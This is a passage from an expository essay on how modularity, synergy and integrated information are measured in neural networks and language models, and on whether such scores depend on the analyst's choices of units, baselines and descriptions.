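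Mediano and colleagues recommend further developing integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density, because these behaved most as measures of mixed independence and integration should. But integrated synergy has a drawback for measuring modularity, because they computed it with minimum mutual information, the function that gives a synergy score above zero for two unconnected clocks.

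All these results are for linear systems with Gaussian noise and cuts into equal halves. The comparison also leaves out the choice of search method for finding a cut, so the disagreement could be larger in practice.

### Is Phi well defined?

The six measures use the states that a system actually visits. IIT's own Phi starts instead from a distribution in which every possible state is equally likely, so that it describes what the mechanism can do and not what it happens to do. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019), the argument is that this Phi has no definite value for most physical systems, for three reasons:

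- The formula needs a distance between states. For binary units one can count the units that differ, but for other units there are several reasonable distances and no principle for choosing one.
- A uniform distribution exists only if the states are finite in number or lie within fixed limits. A neuron's voltage has no exact limits.
- The next state must depend only on the present one. Brain recordings do not have this property.

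Changing the scale of description makes the last two problems worse. IIT requires maximizing Phi over all ways of dividing a system into units, time steps and states, so the maximum is undefined if even one division has no definite value. For example, suppose a counter moves up or down by 1 at random, and we record only whether it is above 100. The chance that it will still be above 100 after the next step depends on how far above 100 it is now, which we did not record.

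Similar problems arise in artificial networks. ReLU activations have no upper limit. Computers store them with finite precision, so the number of possible states is finite. But about half of all floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1, so treating every state as equally likely would give a distribution that reflects the number format. A transformer's next activations also depend on the whole text so far, not only on its latest activations. Including the text in the state solves this, but the state then grows with every token.

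Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021 that the third problem might disappear if the formula used future trajectories instead of only the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation must still predict one part of the system without knowing the present state of another. That requires a probability distribution over the other part's history, which the theory does not supply. Barrett and Mediano had considered making all past histories equally likely, but the result does not converge for systems such as the random counter.

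A more modest reply is to stop treating Phi as a fundamental quantity. Phi has a definite value if the analyst fixes the units, the time step and the distance, and the system has finitely many states and no hidden memory. Measures based on observed states also avoid the second and third problems, provided the system's statistics do not change over time. This is enough to compare how two networks are organized, but the result then depends on the analyst's choices.

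Barrett and colleagues also object to calling such measures approximations of Phi, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error. They call these measures proxies, as gross domestic product is a proxy for living standards, and note that nobody has computed IIT's Phi for any real physical system.

### Effective information and language models

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) published an early application to trained networks, *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*. They set all the neurons in a layer to independent random values, each equally likely, and measured the layer's effective information, which is the information that passes to the next layer. Because the researchers set the values, any dependence they find must come from the connections.

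They also wanted a form of integrated information that is not automatically zero in feedforward networks. They took the effective information of the whole layer and subtracted the information that each neuron alone carries about each neuron in the next layer, summed over all pairs. An XOR of two binary inputs scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two output neurons both copy the same input, the score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The score therefore balances synergy against redundancy. It involves no search for a weakest cut, so two separate XORs score 2 bits even though they are perfectly modular.

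Mattsson and colleagues studied tiny networks. Some classified irises from four measurements, and others classified the digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Even at this size, computing effective information took 10 million random samples per measurement. Effective information changed most when the networks were learning fastest and stayed roughly flat once they had begun to overfit. The digit networks developed more feedforward integration than the iris networks, which Mattsson and colleagues attribute to the harder task. The two kinds of network also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

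Using random values is another choice, and these values include combinations of activations that a trained network may never produce. For this reason, *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) changed the method to feed Gaussian noise only into the network's input and let the noise spread through the layers. It uses the resulting scores to decide which neurons to remove.

Work on language models has mostly replaced Phi with something easier to compute. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) rejects full Phi because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units. It instead computes a simpler quantity, intrinsic information, for each output token and uses it as a reward in training. Intrinsic information covers a system's power to cause and undergo effects, but does not test whether the system can be divided into independent parts, so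 a higher reward is not evidence of greater integration.

Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, offer a newer version of the decomposition used in the study of synergistic attention heads. They build models that match a system as closely as possible while leaving out particular links between sources and targets. Synergy is the distance from the real system to the nearest mixture of these models. For the XOR of two fair bits, every such model is pure noise, and the distance is 1 bit. For two unconnected clocks, one of the models is the system itself, because the link it leaves out never existed, so the synergy is zero. The method therefore avoids the most serious error in the earlier pairwise scores. Liardi and colleagues have applied it to chaotic maps, mammalian brains and financial markets, where it recovered the market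 sectors. They have not yet applied it to a trained neural network.

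## Does every measure contain a decomposition method?

Anyone who measures modularity, synergy or integration has to make choices before getting a number. A sceptic could argue from this that direct measures have no advantage over interpretability tools:

1. Nobody can compute a score and interpret it without choosing units, a strength of dependence and a baseline.
2. Nothing in the network settles those choices.
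3. Different defensible choices lead to different verdicts about the same network.
4. A score's verdict is therefore relative to a method, just as a sparse autoencoder's is.

If the argument works, "this network is an integrated system" only means "this network looks integrated when somebody divides it in a certain way".

### Choices before numbers

Not every measure contains a method for finding modules. Total correlation and the O-information, for example, do not sort units into groups. But both require the analyst to choose a list of units, and that list already divides the network into its smallest parts. Without a baseline, an analyst can compute an n-cut but cannot tell whether the result is high or low.

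But measuring temperature requires choices too, so the need for them is harmless unless the rest of the argument also holds.

### Does the network determine its own units?

Riedl and Rosas write that the choice of parts, target, timescale and redundancy measure "is not given by the theory", and that a part of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer. This may support the sceptic less than it seems to, because examining an object can settle a choice that a theory leaves open. The theory of heat, for example, doesn't specify where a building's walls are, but anyone can find them by looking.

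A network's architecture rules out some ways of dividing it but leaves more than one. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons better candidates for units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. But the architecture also contains heads and layers, and it gives no ranking of these levels. In the residual stream, it provides no preferred coordinates.

The visible boundaries may also be the wrong ones. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* gives the example of muscle contraction, whose mechanism includes neurotransmitters outside the membrane that surrounds each muscle fibre. Attention heads may also be the wrong boundaries, since the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a small language model typically span several heads.

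Integrated information theory aims to derive the units from cause and effect, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose them. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a group of smaller elements can serve as a unit only if it has more integrated information than any of its subsets. Units could be anything from atoms to brain regions, and the right level of detail is the one that gives the whole system the most integrated information.

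However, the units this rule selects can change with the formula used for integrated information. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) examines two noisy AND gates, which can be treated as two small units or one large one. In an earlier analysis, the large unit had more cause-effect power. Under the revised formula, which has an additional term, whether it does depends on how noisy the gates are. The rule also can't identify units in a feedforward network, because every group of neurons has a Phi of zero.

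Other choices depend on what the analysis is for. Kaiser objects that applying Simon's criterion seems to require a threshold that depends on researchers' practical concerns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the right level of precision depends on the interpreter's goals. If ablating one group of neurons changes another group's activity by 2 percent, someone who wants only rough control of the model can treat the groups as separate, but someone who has to guarantee its behaviour may not be able to.

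The sceptic's second step is therefore too strong for units, because the architecture rules out some units. It is more plausible for thresholds, targets and timescales, which depend on the question being asked.

### Verdicts that survive a change of method

Different choices can change the conclusion. Changing the baseline reversed the conclusion about networks trained with L1 regularization, rescaling one neuron changed which modules scored best, and rewriting two bits turned synergy into redundancy. But these cases do not show that every conclusion is this sensitive to such choices.

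Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes a long scientific tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on a phenomenon. Eronen, in *Robustness and reality*, argues that this kind of robustness can justify believing that the things scientists study are real.

Some networks would pass such a test easily. Suppose a ReLU network consists of two halves with separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them. The n-cut is zero, ablating one half leaves the other unchanged, and rescaling neurons cannot create a connection. A score based on correlation might not separate the halves if their inputs were correlated, but there is good reason to discount that result, because their activity can be correlated without any exchange between them.

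Riedl and Rosas describe a finding of synergy that does not depend on the redundancy function. In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people answered questions alone and then with an AI's help. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, Riedl and Rosas take its information about the outcome to be roughly zero. If no term in the decomposition is negative, the AI's unique information and the redundancy must also be roughly zero. People still did better with the AI than alone, which Riedl and Rosas attribute to synergy. However, the study's main evidence was the rate of correct answers, so expressing the result in bits involves some interpretation.

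The reasoning is more secure when somebody has measured the information directly. For example, if one neuron carries no information about the answer, another carries 0.3 bits, and the two together carry 0.8 bits, the synergy is 0.5 bits under every non-negative function.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses this problem for scientific models that reach the same result from different simplifying assumptions. The agreement makes it less likely that one of those assumptions produced the result, but only if the assumptions are independent of each other. Suppose two scores each report modules in 20 percent of networks that have none. Both will report modules in 4 percent of these networks if their errors are independent, but in 20 percent if they always make the same errors, in which case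 the second score adds no evidence.

When a network is divided into two groups of equal volume, Q = (1 − n-cut)/2, so a split with a higher Q always has a lower n-cut. Agreement between the two scores about which split is better is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting results for an alternative choice of parts and of target, and for a second redundancy measure from a different family that could disagree with the first. The study of language-model agents that they cite as an example compared I<sub>min</sub> with minimum mutual information. Both measures wrongly assign 1 bit of synergy to two unconnected clocks, so comparing them would not reveal this error. The study's separate check for the agents' persistence over time addresses the error more directly.

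When methods differ more, conclusions about ordinary trained networks often change. Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by what drives them gave different groups than grouping them by what they affect. A more robust result is the community of copying heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang found from the weights and then tested by ablation. This result supports a claim about one group of heads, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the partition.

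### Facts about a network and a description

A verdict that is relative to a description can still be a fact about the network. Dennett (1991) makes the general case in *Real Patterns* with pictures of 900 black or white dots, each showing five black bars with some dots flipped at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can also describe the bars and then specify which dots are flipped. If a quarter of the dots are flipped, specifying them takes about 730 bits with an efficient code, so describing the bars still saves space. If half are flipped, specifying them takes about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

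Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern in this sense is a relation between data and a description, and whether it holds doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

A modularity score is likewise a fact about a network under a given split. Two triangles joined by an edge have a Q of 0.357 when split into the triangles, whoever chose the split. A particular sparse autoencoder's accuracy in reconstructing a layer's activations is a fact in the same sense. So the sceptic is right that scores and tools have the same standing, but that does not mean either fails to describe the network.

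Dennett accepts that the same data can contain several real patterns. Jones might predict the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown using a complicated one with few. Both can make money betting on their predictions, and there may be no reason to call one pattern right and the other wrong.

Dennett contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations of a person's mind to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which express the same temperature in different units. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions about a particular decision and still be equally reliable in the long run. The groupings Lange and colleagues found are more like Dennett's patterns than Davidson's scales, because no formula converts one grouping into the other and each captures similarities that the other misses.

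Philosophers of biology have a related dispute about the boundaries of mechanisms. Kaiser describes a realist position on which scientists choose the phenomenon to explain, but once they have specified it precisely, the boundary of the mechanism is a matter of fact. Bechtel holds that scientists impose the boundaries.

Lee and Dewhurst (2021), in *The mechanistic stance*, distinguish three ways in which a mechanism may depend on a perspective. In the mildest, scientists choose which phenomenon to explain. Once they choose the circulation of blood, it is an objective fact that the heart's function is to pump. In the second, they choose which regularities to use in an explanation, although the regularities exist before anyone takes a perspective. In the strongest, the function that somebody assigns to a component helps determine its place in the mechanism's hierarchy of parts.

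A realist can use this position to defend a claim such as "these 40 neurons produce French verb endings on this dataset", because the claim specifies a phenomenon. Q and the n-cut usually support claims such as "this network has 12 modules", which don't specify one, so a realist about mechanisms has less reason to expect a single correct partition.

If two methods group a network's neurons differently, the difference may be informative about the network. Kaiser discusses "interactionally complex" systems, in which the boundaries of the parts depend on the theoretical perspective. On this view, a researcher need not choose between two groupings of neurons, and can report how well they match. A network that divides into the same groups by weights, activity and ablation is organized differently from one whose groups depend on the method.

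### The best score over all descriptions

An analyst could define a network's modularity as its best score under any description, instead of choosing one description. The informal proposal from 2022 does this for partitions by taking the division with the least exchange of information as the real one, so the analyst does not have to choose a partition. A fixed set of units has finitely many partitions, so the lowest exchange is well defined even if nobody can find it.

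Extending the idea to units makes the score trivial, because rescaling alone would reduce the best two-way n-cut to zero for every ReLU network with at least two hidden layers. For a single linear layer, rotations are enough. A singular value decomposition finds rotated coordinates in which each output depends on at most one input, so any linear layer can look like a set of separate channels.

Analysts can make almost any hidden layer look modular if they may relabel its activations however they like. Suppose a layer turns the bits (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *a* XOR *b*). Each output comes from exactly one input, so we can label the output (1, 1) by the input that produced it, (1, 0), and do the same for the others. With these labels, the layer just copies two separate bits. The same relabeling works for every hidden layer, provided no two inputs produce the same activations. The whole computation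 then seems to happen between the final hidden layer and the output.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an alignment map, which reversibly re-encodes a layer's activations, and assign parts of the new code to variables in the algorithm.
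2. Run the network on one input, and replace one part of the code with its value from another input.
3. Reverse the re-encoding and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

They prove that if the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations.

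In experiments, Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm even with networks that could not do the task, which was to identify who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a complicated enough map, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were still random.

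The best score is therefore meaningful only if the measure penalises complicated descriptions. Dennett makes this point about a scheme that names the six pictures A to F and sends a single letter. The scheme looks efficient, but a general version would need a name for every possible picture, and those names would be 900 bits long. Relabelling a hidden layer similarly leaves information uncounted, because the list of which output came from which input already contains the layer's whole computation. A fair comparison adds the length of the re-encoding to the length of the network's description in the new terms.

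The experiments suggest that how complex the map needs to be reflects something about the network. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect alignment from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore made the algorithm easier to locate, and a score with no limit on the map's complexity would not have shown this.

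It is unclear how heavily to penalize a map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy, and they note that researchers never settled the same question for the small models used in probing.

Algorithmic information theory offers a partial answer. It measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, a description by parts that saves a million bits in one language also saves space in the other, but a saving of 1,000 bits may disappear. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of layers in a map or the rank of a matrix, and these can rank descriptions differently.

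A short description is not always useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also equate structure with compressibility, but point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. According to McAllister, Dennett's criteria for real patterns include projectability as well as economy, so a real pattern should hold beyond the data used to find it. For example, a partition found on one set of prompts should predict the effects of ablation on another.

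Testing on new data does not remove the need for a penalty, however. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that the perfect map can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. But when they scored their maps on inputs left out of training, the random networks still passed.

Researchers can sometimes compare networks without agreeing on how heavily to penalize complexity, by plotting the best accuracy for each network at each level of complexity. If network X has higher accuracy than network Y at every level, X is easier to divide whatever the penalty. If the curves cross, the comparison depends on how much complexity the analyst will accept.

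### One partition against all of them

One good partition is enough to show that a network can be divided, and anyone can check it. Showing that a network cannot be divided is harder, because the claim covers every admissible partition. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) states this requirement for Phi, which is high only if every possible partition affects the information that many mechanisms in the system specify. Even for 64 neurons, a computer that checked a billion two-way splits per second would need about 290 years to check them all.

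An incomplete search is biased towards integration. It can miss the partition with the lowest n-cut, so the lowest n-cut that a researcher reports may be above the true minimum but can't be below it. The same is true of the loss at the weakest cut in Phi. If two networks are equally divisible but one is harder to search, that one will tend to look more integrated.

A good partition of a network's neurons remains available when researchers also allow directions in activation space as units. But a finding that no good partition exists may no longer hold, because the new units may make one possible. Allowing more kinds of units also makes a finding that a good partition exists less informative, until every network can be divided.

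A tool's failure to find modules is still evidence that a network has none, and this evidence is stronger if the tool usually finds modules that do exist. Researchers can estimate how often it does by building modules into similar networks and testing the tool on them. Suppose modules are as likely as not before the search, and the tool never reports modules that aren't there. If it finds 95 percent of real modules, a failed search lowers their probability from 50 to about 5 percent. If it finds 30 percent, the probability falls only to about 41 percent. The estimated detection rate may be too high if the modules that researchers build are easier to find than the ones that training produces.

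A certified lower bound, such as the eigenvalue bound on the n-cut, does not depend on any tool's success rate. After a failed search, it also helps a researcher decide whether to try a better search of the same graph, which is pointless if the bound is high but may be worthwhile if it is low.

The bound applies only to the graph it is computed from. For the rotated linear network, it correctly rules out a good split of that graph, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network is integrated, because in other coordinates the network consists of two separate paths.

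Certifying integration more generally requires proving a bound for every description within an agreed limit on complexity. This is more realistic for ReLU neurons, which in general allow only reordering and rescaling, than for the residual stream. Reordering leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and fixing the norm of each neuron's weights removes the freedom to rescale, so one eigenvalue calculation covers both. The calculation still assumes that neurons are the units, that groups do not overlap, and that absolute weights measure how strongly neurons depend on one another.
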